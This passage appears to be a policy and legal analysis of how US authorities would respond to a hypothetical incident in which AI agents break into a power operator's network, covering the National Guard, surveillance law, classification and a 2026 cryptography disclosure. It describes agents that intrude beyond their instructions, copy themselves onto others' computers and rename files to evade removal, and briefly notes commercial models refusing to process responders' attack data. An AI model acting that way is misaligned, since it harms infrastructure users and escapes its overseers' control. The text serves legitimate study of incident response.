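Winona County, in southeastern Minnesota, suffered two ransomware attacks in 2026. It paid a ransom of $128,539 after the January attack, according to *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again* (Work, 2026). Different criminals attacked on April 6. The county was already working with the FBI, state agencies and a private security firm, but it asked for the National Guard because the incident was more than they could handle. Governor Tim Walz signed an order for Guard assistance on April 7.

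CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack* reported that the Guard sent 15 specialists, who helped restore systems and looked for other weaknesses. Ben Klinger, the county's emergency management director, said they made the work "much faster, much more in-depth". The order was to last until the emergency subsided.

The attack disrupted services for at least a week and cost the county close to $300,000, according to MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026). In December the state agreed to cover 75% of that. Response costs and the ransom for the January attack had totaled about $325,000. The similar totals are weak evidence about the Guard's effect, since the attackers were different and the damage may have been too.

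As in Minnesota, the National Guard in Nebraska supported a civilian-led response in October 2026, when an intrusion disrupted phone and internet service in the city of North Platte and the surrounding county. Topping reports that the governor authorised the Guard's cyber team to help while the state's civilian emergency agency coordinated the response.

### Help from other states

A state without enough specialists can borrow some through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement that Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. Once the governor who needs help declares an emergency, another state can send its Guard team, and the receiving state is normally expected to repay the cost. The team stays under its own officers, but the receiving state's emergency officials direct its work. For liability, the compact treats team members as agents of the receiving state,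 which protects them if they make an honest mistake.

One limit of the compact matters in the power case, which is that a state may keep whatever it needs for its own protection. In August 2026, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* described attacks that officials suspected Iran-backed hackers had carried out. If AI agents spread to utilities in a dozen states, each governor would have good reason to keep the local team at home, leaving fewer teams available through the compact when many states needed help.

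The compact also does not authorise Guard members to use military force in another state for any purpose for which the Posse Comitatus Act would bar using the Army. A visiting team could repair the operator's network, but the compact would not be a sound basis for sending the team to seize the rented servers.

### The dual-status commander

If the governor has sent a Guard team to the operator and the Pentagon then sends active-duty specialists at CISA's request, the two teams would normally share a dual-status commander, who answers to both the state and federal governments. The commander can be a Guard officer whom the president also places in federal service, or a federal officer who accepts a state commission.

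The commander can give both teams a common schedule and stop them from wiping each other's evidence, but cannot settle a dispute between the two chains of command. The Pentagon might want to leave some agents running for a day to learn where they send their data, while the governor wants them removed before another hospital loses power. The commander would have to refer that disagreement to both governments. CISA, the operator and the state could reduce the risk of such a dispute by agreeing on priorities before the federal team arrives.

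This arrangement has worked for storms, but a cyber team may log in from another state and never meet the commander. In 2016, GAO found that the commander's role lacked guidance for cyber incidents, which is a good reason to practise it.

### The Guard as a model for AI incidents

Part of the case for the Guard is that its officers may already know the people they would work with. In 2024 and 2025, Minnesota's coordinators recorded more than 200 meetings and other contacts with partners, including infrastructure companies, the FBI and CISA. If the power operator's staff know the officer who arrives, they have less reason to spend the first morning arguing over access. Local voters can also hold the governor responsible for what the team does.

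Guard members' civilian careers are another strength. Lengyel said that part-timers can bring skills the military sometimes lacks, and in an AI emergency a software engineer who works with agents every day could be more useful than a career soldier. The National Governors Association (2023) has suggested that states search their Guard's records for people with IT training, who may be serving in unrelated units. Some units also practise on industrial equipment. In a Virginia National Guard exercise, soldiers and civilian partners trained on industrial control and electrical systems, then defended a network against a team playing the attackers.

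Those careers also limit how many people a governor can call on. Stefanie Horvath, Saint Paul's head of information security in 2025, was also a Guard general and a member of the cyber unit. She stayed in her city job during the attack, which was surely right, but it meant the Guard did not gain an extra person. The same would probably happen if a member of the state's team worked for the power operator or the model's developer. A member employed by the developer would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether its model was to blame.

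The hardest limit to overcome is the number of people available. Saint Paul and Winona County together used 49 Guard members. If both attacks had come in the same week and all 49 had come from the cyber units, they would have taken up almost all of Minnesota's cyber force. Minnesota is also unusually well supplied. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that it was one of only three states with a complete cyber protection team, while other teams were split between states. By 2025 the Guard had 23 cyber units, according to the Star Tribune, still fewer than one for every two states. Jones (2026), in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*, reports that state technology and security chiefs also say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare.

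Responding to AI agents would also require different skills from the ones these teams use most. Minnesota's training priorities are ransomware, network monitoring, finding weaknesses, removing intruders and protecting industrial systems. All of these would help at the power operator, but none requires a team to recognise how a particular AI model behaves. The early-access scheme for powerful models is federal, so a Guard team might first encounter a new model on a victim's network. In August 2026, California announced its own programme to protect infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026).

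A cheaper improvement would be to put an open-weight model on the teams' own equipment, because commercial models might refuse to process a team's attack data, as they did with much of Hugging Face's. Minnesota already keeps state-owned laptops, servers and forensic software ready for use.

The president could also call the team into federal service in the middle of the response. In October 2020 the Pentagon mobilised more than 30 of the roughly 40 members of Minnesota's cyber protection team to Fort Meade to help defend military networks. WJON's *MN National Guard’s Cyber Protection Team Returns Home* reports that they began returning only at the end of November 2021. The recent court rulings on Guard deployments in Los Angeles and Chicago concern a different power and would not clearly prevent an ordinary mobilisation like this one.

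A call-up would be most likely if federal officials thought a foreign state had sent the agents, because Cyber Command would then want more specialists for the Pentagon's own networks. Wrongly blaming a foreign state could therefore take Guard members away from restoring the power. The governor could not veto the order, but could have contractors work beside the Guard from the first days so they would be ready to take over, as contractors did in Saint Paul.

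## Limits on intelligence monitoring of domestic networks

The Guard team, the contractors and any federal specialists can examine the power operator's network because the company has let them in. But much of the evidence about the agents is on the rented servers and in the model supplier's records. The protection American law gives this data depends on whether it is in transit or stored, who holds it, and whether the government wants it for a criminal case or for intelligence.

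### What responders would want to read

| What they want | Who has it | Main law | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the operator's network | The operator | Wiretap Act | The operator's permission |
| Live traffic to and from the rented servers | The data centre | Wiretap Act, or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | A court order |
| The addresses and times of that traffic | The data centre or an internet provider | Pen/trap statute | A court order that is easier to get |
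| Files stored on the rented servers | The data centre | Fourth Amendment and Stored Communications Act | A warrant |
| A customer's prompts and the model's replies | The model's developer or a cloud company | Probably the same two | Probably a warrant |
| Logs of a developer's own tests | The developer | No special statute | A request or a subpoena |

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches. Officials normally need a warrant to search, and to get one they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment does not stop a company from reading its own records on its own initiative. Courts long treated information that people gave to a company as unprotected, but the Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's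 records of a customer's movements.

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of a communication in transit. The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* counts any transfer of data as a communication, so messages between two AI agents qualify even if no person wrote them. Addresses and times are not contents. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, a government lawyer can get a court order to collect them by certifying that they are likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation.

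FISA covers electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers most of what the intelligence agencies do abroad. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the Senate Judiciary Committee that agencies can collect messages between foreign targets and Americans overseas with no statute or court involved, as long as they don't deliberately target the Americans (Goitein, 2026).

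In the power case, the NSA could therefore monitor a server abroad and see what the agents there sent to the operator, but it could not simply extend that monitoring to the American data centre. Order 12333 lets the NSA lend equipment and experts to other federal agencies, so NSA staff could help the FBI analyse servers that the FBI had lawfully searched.

### Prompts and model logs

None of these statutes mentions prompts, so their legal status depends largely on who was running the model.

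If a developer was running its own agents, it owns the logs and no customer's privacy is involved. OpenAI could show METR its agents' transcripts without anyone going to court.

If a customer was using the model through a developer's service, the closest comparison is probably email. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to read emails stored with a provider. The Stored Communications Act also protects data that customers send to a public storage or processing service, but only if the provider may not use the contents for other purposes. Customers' prompts might therefore fall outside that protection if the developer's terms allow it to train models on them. Investigators would still do best to get a warrant, because the evidence should then survive a legal challenge however a court reads the Act.

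An agent's written reasoning is harder to classify because no person sent it to anyone. But an agent that sorts a customer's emails may quote them in its reasoning, which is a good argument for giving that reasoning the same protection as the emails.

If a customer ran an open-weight model on rented servers, the prompts would be files on those servers, and the FBI would need a warrant for the data centre.

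### Two laws with expiry dates

Section 702 of FISA allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress let it lapse on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders in force continue until they expire. The FISA Court, which supervises intelligence surveillance in secret, approved the latest set on March 17, 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can therefore continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target.

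Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse of Section 702 was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. Starks (2026) reported in *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* that Representative Jim Himes also wanted the renewal passed before the new Congress arrived, while advocacy groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

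Section 702 would help in the power case only if the data centre's customer were a foreigner abroad and the information fit one of the four subjects that Goitein lists: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and certain drug trafficking. Investigators could probably use it against a Chinese intelligence officer who had rented the servers from Shanghai. They could not use it against AI agents whose owner was unknown, because software has no nationality and they would have no identified foreigner to target.

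The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or each other, after removing personal information unrelated to the threat. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and its current extension ends on December 11, 2026. Banks and utilities want the protections to last until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech.

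If the Act lapsed again during the power emergency, the operator could still warn other utilities about the flaw the agents had used, but its lawyers would probably want to check each message first. The Act also suits attacks better than accidents, because it mostly covers information about malicious activity. It would probably cover an instruction telling an agent to break into a utility, but it might not cover a harmless instruction that had gone wrong, which investigators would need just as much.

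### Disclosure when lives are at risk

The Stored Communications Act lets a company give the government a customer's messages without a warrant in an emergency. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the company must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may disclose only communications relating to the emergency. A similar exception covers account records.

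This would probably be the fastest way to learn who had rented the servers once the blackout threatened hospital patients. If the only harm were lost business, the exception would not apply, but the data centre could still disclose what was necessary to protect its own property.

However, the company can refuse. Its decision may depend on what officials tell it, since a data centre operator cannot independently verify whether patients are in danger. An official who was sure that China had sent the agents might describe the risk too confidently.

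The law requires that Congress get a yearly count of the accounts involved when companies disclose messages this way, but only for disclosures to the Justice Department. If the data centre gave the messages to the NSA instead, the accounts would not appear in that count. The choice of lead agency therefore affects oversight as well as speed.

### Seven days of surveillance without an order

According to the U.S. Code, FISA lets the attorney general approve surveillance before a judge does, but only if there is no time to get an order first and the facts are strong enough to justify one. The attorney general must inform a judge when approving the surveillance and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and officials generally cannot use the results unless they concern a threat of death or serious injury.

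The emergency procedure saves time, but officials still need probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2021) lists governments, terrorist groups, foreign political organisations and a few other kinds of foreign power. An AI system acting on its own is none of these. FISA's definition of a "person" includes any "entity", so a government lawyer might argue that a group of AI agents counts as one. But the group would still have to be working for a foreign power, and investigators do not know whether it is.

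Probable cause requires much less certainty than retaliation should. In the earlier example, a 0.61 probability that a state was responsible was far too low for a counter-attack. It might be enough for surveillance, which could also show that the suspicion was wrong. But a judge would not accept general odds and would want facts about this customer, such as a payment from a known front company.

Criminal law offers an alternative that doesn't require a foreign connection. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the Wiretap Act allows senior Justice Department officials to authorise up to 48 hours of interception before applying to a judge. They need grounds to believe that an individual is committing a crime. An intrusion at a power company easily provides those grounds on the first day. But if investigators then find that nobody intended any harm, their basis for further interception weakens,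 even though the AI agents remain just as dangerous. By then, investigators may know who owns the agents, and the owner can consent to the monitoring.

### Whether an AI agent can be a trespasser

Investigators can also monitor an intruder without a court order if the owner of the computer agrees. The U.S. Code's *§ 2511. Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) sets four conditions for watching a "computer trespasser":

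- The owner or operator of the computer authorises it.
- The investigation is lawful.
- Investigators have reasonable grounds to think the communications will be relevant.
- They collect only communications to or from the trespasser.

FISA exempts the same kind of monitoring, so intelligence agencies can use this route too. It may not cover an AI that breaks into the power operator's network, however, because a trespasser is defined as a "person" who gets into a computer without authorisation. The Wiretap Act's list of persons includes individuals, officials, companies and other organisations, but not software.

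The government's best answer is that whoever launched the agents entered the network through them. The definition does not require a trespasser to have intended the break-in, so this argument could cover a customer who launched them carelessly. It would be weaker if the agents had copied themselves onto a stranger's computer and nobody was running them in any ordinary sense. The exception also excludes anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access, so if the agents belonged to the operator's own maintenance supplier, investigators could not treat the supplier as a trespasser.

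The operator can avoid this problem for much of the traffic because its computers are at one end of many of the agents' exchanges, and a party to a communication can consent to its interception. Congress could resolve it for the rest by extending the definition to automated systems.

The exception helps little at the data centre. Whoever rented the servers had a contract to use them, so they were probably a customer there even while trespassing on the power company's systems. Investigators would also have to separate the agents' traffic from that of other customers on the same equipment.

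### One warrant for many computers

A federal judge can normally authorise searches only in the judge's own district. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single warrant for remote searches elsewhere if someone has used technology to hide where the computers are. It also allows one in a hacking investigation if the damaged computers are in five or more of the country's 94 federal districts.

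The FBI has used such warrants to remove malicious software from other people's machines. In April 2021 it removed backdoors that hackers had planted on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email server software. It did this by sending each server a command to delete the backdoor, but it did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in. In December 2023 it deleted malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its attacks on American infrastructure.

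To search one data centre, the FBI could ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant. The broader rule would help if the AI agents spread to office computers in ten states. That rule might not cover servers that someone had rented to run the agents, because a server running the software its customer installed is not obviously damaged. The FBI could then try to rely on the rule about hidden locations. Neither rule clearly authorises a search of computers abroad.

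AI agents would also be harder to remove than the malware in those operations. In 2021 the FBI knew the name and location of the file it had to delete on each server. Agents can rename their files and write new tools after investigators have listed the old ones. Carrying out a warrant to delete "the agents and anything they created" could destroy an innocent customer's work. A judge could reasonably require the FBI to copy each machine first and test its removal method on a few machines before using it on hundreds.

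### The blind spot at home

Security officials argue that these limits help attackers avoid detection. General Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that foreign hackers were using American servers because they knew his agencies could not watch them there. An attacker can rent a server in minutes, but the FBI may need a day or more to identify it and get a warrant. Volt Typhoon's routers are good evidence for this, since the group used them to make foreign attacks look like ordinary American traffic.

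Intelligence officials think that requiring warrants to search data the government already holds would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

The Hugging Face intrusion supports requiring private companies to check their records quickly, rather than widening NSA monitoring of American networks. The missing information was in OpenAI's own logs, and wider monitoring might have detected the traffic without showing whose agents had produced it. Private companies can already see much of what the NSA cannot, and this requirement would be less intrusive than giving an intelligence agency standing access to domestic traffic, as Japan's 2025 cyber defence law does for some communications.

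### Mission creep, retention and prosecutions

Civil liberties groups reply that surveillance powers rarely stay within their original purpose. Congress passed Section 702 mainly to deal with terrorism and other foreign threats, but Goitein traces how it came to cover drug trafficking and the vetting of travellers. Agencies generally keep the data for at least five years. FBI staff have searched it for information on protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress without good reason. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' data in some criminal investigations, and Goitein found that the FBI never got one.

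The FBI's reported searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before, which the intelligence director's office described as "slightly increased". Goitein says the FBI did not track one of its search methods, so the true totals for earlier years are unknown. The number of foreign targets rose by about 20% in 2025, to 349,823.

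Defenders of the searches reject the legal objection. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. It notes that the FISA Court has held four times that these searches are not separate Fourth Amendment events. But in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled in December 2024 that such searches had required a warrant. She still let prosecutors keep the evidence because the officials had acted in good faith.

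That result shows why later prosecutions worry critics. FISA's privacy rules expressly allow agencies to keep and share evidence of a crime, whatever the original purpose of the surveillance. The Wiretap Act bars illegally intercepted phone calls from court, but not emails or other data. If investigators copied everything on the shared hardware at the data centre and found signs of tax fraud by another customer, that customer might face charges despite having had nothing to do with the blackout.

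AI makes old data more useful, since a model can read in an afternoon what would take analysts years. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting Claude's use in domestic mass surveillance. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional. The dispute suggests that a supplier's contract is a fragile safeguard, though it does not prove that the Pentagon planned domestic mass surveillance.

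### Matching safeguards to objections

| Objection | Safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency access spreads to other uses | Each approval names one incident and ends on a fixed date | Officials have to reapply during a long emergency |
| Agencies keep bystanders' data | The data centre searches its own records and hands over only matches; agencies delete what proves irrelevant | Deleted data cannot help with a later attack |
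| Data leads to unrelated prosecutions | A judge approves searches for Americans, and courts exclude evidence of unrelated minor crimes | Some offenders escape prosecution |
| Nobody outside can check | Every agency reports its emergency requests, and account holders learn of them afterwards | Notice may have to wait until the agents are gone |
| Warrants take too long | A judge is on call, and the FBI prepares draft applications in advance | Judges may get used to approving standard forms |

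These safeguards address different problems. A warrant rule for searches would not reduce how much data agencies collect, and a deletion date would not prevent misuse in the first week. The warrant that civil liberties groups want for Section 702 data would protect only Americans. The FBI's record from 2018 to 2024 suggests that any such rule needs outside auditors who can see the search logs.

In an AI emergency, officials may begin surveillance with a mistaken belief about who is responsible for the AI agents. If they got a FISA order on the theory that China had sent the agents, then learned that an American company had lost control of them, the legal basis for the surveillance would be gone. The law should also cover this case by requiring the government to tell the judge promptly and stop collecting. The government should then have to delete the data or ask a court for permission to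 keep what it still needs to remove the agents.

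## Secrecy when intelligence agencies lead the response

An intelligence agency can bring a response information that nobody else has, but it also brings rules that limit who may use that information. Suppose the NSA has intercepted a message suggesting that a foreign intelligence officer rented the servers used against the power operator. The operator's engineers, the governor and the hospitals running on generators all need part of what the NSA knows, but the law may bar the agency from showing most of them the message itself.

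### What officials classify

The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. Officials may classify information if they can describe how its release would damage national security and if it fits one of the order's categories. In the power case, four kinds of information could qualify:

- Sources and methods. The intercept would show the foreign service which of its accounts the NSA can read.
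- Vulnerabilities. Officials might classify the flaw the agents used, especially if military bases have the same equipment.
- Model capabilities. A test result could show that a particular model can break into power equipment without human help.
- The attribution. Naming the state responsible could give away the source behind the finding, and it would affect foreign relations.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. They can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, so the power operator could normally publish its own logs even if the NSA objected.

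### Who can help

To see classified information, a person normally needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a reason to know it. The background check for a clearance can take months. A 2010 executive order lets governors skip the check, but not the engineers who advise them.

| Helper | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's engineers | The flaw, the agents' server addresses and a fix | The intercept |
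| The model's developer | Times, addresses and stolen credentials to compare with its logs | The intercept |
| State emergency officials | The likely length and spread of the blackout | Technical details of the flaw |
| Hospitals | How long to plan on generator power, and whether their own systems are at risk | The attribution |
| A server company abroad | Addresses, times and a lawful request | The intercept |
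| Independent researchers | Records of the agents' activity and the evidence for the attribution | The names of human sources |

Most of these people could do their jobs without the secret information. Researchers are the exception, because they cannot test an attribution without seeing the evidence for it. The bigger practical problem arises when officials classify a whole briefing because one item in it is secret.

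In March 2020, Reuters reported that the White House had told the Department of Health and Human Services to treat high-level coronavirus meetings as classified. Officials had held dozens of these meetings since mid-January to discuss the spread of infection, quarantines and travel restrictions. Government experts without clearances could not attend, and one official said those excluded included "some very critical people". The National Security Council replied that it had insisted on transparency from the start.

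Some of the information about China may have deserved protection, but a general discussion about quarantine probably did not. Nobody has shown how much the exclusions changed the response. In the power case, a classified meeting at the NSA could shut out the one engineer who recognised the agents' behaviour. Officials could avoid this by discussing the intercept separately, so that the engineer could attend the rest of the meeting.

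### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

The NSA might already know about the flaw the agents used, and might be using it to spy on foreign networks. Telling the manufacturer would protect American utilities but would probably end the NSA's access to those networks. The government handles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017.

An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest, which can include the CIA and the Commerce Department, have five working days to agree or object. If they cannot agree, a review board votes. It considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, what intelligence the flaw provides and how the decision would affect companies and allies. Once a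 year, the board reviews any decision to keep a flaw secret.

Whether an agency should keep a software flaw secret or disclose it depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it. Ablon and Bogart estimated in a 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Suppose that keeping a flaw secret for a year brings intelligence worth 5 units, and that an enemy who found it would do 60 units of harm. At 5.7%, the expected harm is about 3.4 units, less than the 5 units gained, so keeping the secret is worthwhile. Once the chance of rediscovery passes 5/60, or about 8%, disclosure is better. These values are illustrative, but they show how AI models that find flaws faster could make disclosure the better choice for the same flaw, because they make rediscovery more likely.

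Secret hacking tools can also be stolen. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals. This was partly because organisations were slow to install the fix, but an earlier warning would have given Microsoft and its users more time.

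In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the process is biased toward secrecy and that people outside the national security agencies should have a say in it. He also thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The process was designed for flaws that the government finds, but AI companies now find important ones too.

### Classified testing and the publication halt

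Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) no role in its classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. CAISI had been testing models and publishing some of its results. While the White House was working on the order, CAISI was also told to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

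On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had gone further and told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the report relied on several people familiar with the matter.

In a letter dated June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and, where possible, keep publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign theft and sabotage were real risks. His best example was CAISI's research on security weaknesses in models from China's DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses decide what to avoid. He also pointed out that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to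 share assessments with developers and researchers.

The administration does not appear to have replied publicly to Budd. Two weeks before his letter, a White House spokesperson had told Axios that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, and the Commerce Department had declined to discuss CAISI's absence from the order. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The halt therefore seems real, although only unnamed sources have described the June instruction.

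Some results may reasonably be kept secret, because a detailed report on which model is best at attacking power equipment would help an attacker choose one. But a power operator may use AI agents for maintenance, and without the results it has no independent way to learn that a model tends to go beyond its instructions. A summary could warn the model's customers about that tendency without explaining how to exploit it.

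Secrecy has also made the testing scheme hard to check. Protect Democracy sued several agencies for information about it (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later withheld key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

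The scheme may matter more than a voluntary one normally would. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming sources, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more closely than the public knows. The Brennan Center asked in June what would happen if the government and a developer disagreed about a model when the testing period ended. If officials settle such disputes in private, outsiders cannot tell whether they stopped a dangerous model or misread a test.

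### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

Later in 2026, AI companies gave the government a different kind of secret, in the form of weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or spoke | What they learned or said |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell them about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, according to VandeHei |
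| By December 3 | Cloudflare and Britain's cyber agency | Cloudflare receives a briefing; the British learn of a discovery from their American partner through classified channels |
| December 2 | The public | The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office disclose that AI companies have found problems affecting some cryptography in use |
| December 3 | The public | Britain's cyber agency confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
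| December 5 | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their researchers separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long the public waited to be told. VandeHei traces the private talks to the summer, but early progress on the mathematics is not the same as a confirmed flaw. He also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused.

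The public received fairly specific advice. The NSA's guidance, written mainly for the government's most sensitive systems and their contractors, told operators to inventory the cryptography in their systems, replace listed methods and move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist future quantum computers. It suggested a larger version of the established RSA method as a stopgap for equipment that cannot be upgraded yet (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian standards, urged everyone to speed up the change and start with high-risk systems. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advised ordinary users only to keep their software up to date.

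The power operator could have followed this advice without knowing the flaw, but it would have had more trouble deciding what to replace first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (another common method) were affected. An operator that took Prince literally might have rushed to replace RSA equipment that the NSA was willing to leave in place for now.

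Officials also gave conflicting accounts of the urgency. The NSA described a "significant threat", but said in a joint statement with the other agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, offers a plausible explanation. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later, and the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more. Most people have no such secrets, so a weakness that is serious for the NSA may not be urgent for them.

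### What secrecy achieved

Secrecy kept the attack methods from the public, which matters because a working attack would help a criminal much more than a hint would. It was less effective at hiding where the weakness was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the cryptographic methods the NSA wanted operators to look for with those it left alone. He concluded that the weakness was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, made a similar inference and later heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. He stressed that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against real systems.

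The list is weaker evidence than it may seem. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems. But advice on repairing a flaw nearly always reveals something about it. If Valsorda was right, specialists needed about a day to find the general area of the flaw, and foreign intelligence services could have done the same.

The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, although they did not say whether these were the same ones, and they warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Schneier expects restrictions on cryptography work at OpenAI to help for a few months, until open models catch up. That time could still be valuable if companies use it to replace the affected systems.

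The evidence that secrecy prevented panic is poor. Soghoian describes people reacting to fragments of information and worries that rushed upgrades could take important systems offline. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, was more than 25% below its December 1 close by the afternoon of December 5, according to The Rupture Brief. The fall shows that a vague warning can also cause alarm, but it does not prove that openness would have been better, because naming the algorithm might have caused a bigger fall.

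Confusion also spread to the press. On December 2, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to research Anthropic had published two days earlier on a different kind of cryptography. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official distinguished the two the next day. Anthropic had shown the published research to the government and outside cryptographers before releasing it, and experts soon judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. Openness was easier because the attack was not practical, but it still gave people a result they could check. Soghoian understands that experts who know about the secret findings have promised not to discuss them.

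He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and used them. There is no public evidence that it did. But an agency that both breaks codes and advises the public on them has a conflict of interest, and secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out how it handled that conflict.

While an incident is still in progress, the worst effect of secrecy may be that nobody tests an attribution, because the people best placed to correct a mistake may lack clearances. A developer cannot compare its logs with an attack it has never heard of. If officials had classified the Hugging Face intrusion and privately blamed a foreign state, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the attack with its own agents.

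### Partial remedies

A tear-line report puts the secret details above a line and a version that officials can share below it. In the power case, the report could describe the intercepted message above the line and, below it, list server addresses, explain how the agents get back in and recommend a fix. The operator and the developer could start work within the hour. But removing the source also removes most of the evidence for blaming a foreign state, so the shared version should state how confident the analysts are and what else could explain the incident.

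Temporary clearances help when someone needs the classified information itself. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency head can also share it with a person who has no clearance if there is an imminent threat to life or the country needs defending. According to Reuters, the FBI gave bank security staff one-day clearances in 2013 for a secure videoconference about who was attacking their websites. An engineer from the model's developer could join a similar briefing and challenge the attribution. However, clearances normally go only to American citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens. A secrecy agreement may also stop the engineer from telling colleagues what to look for.

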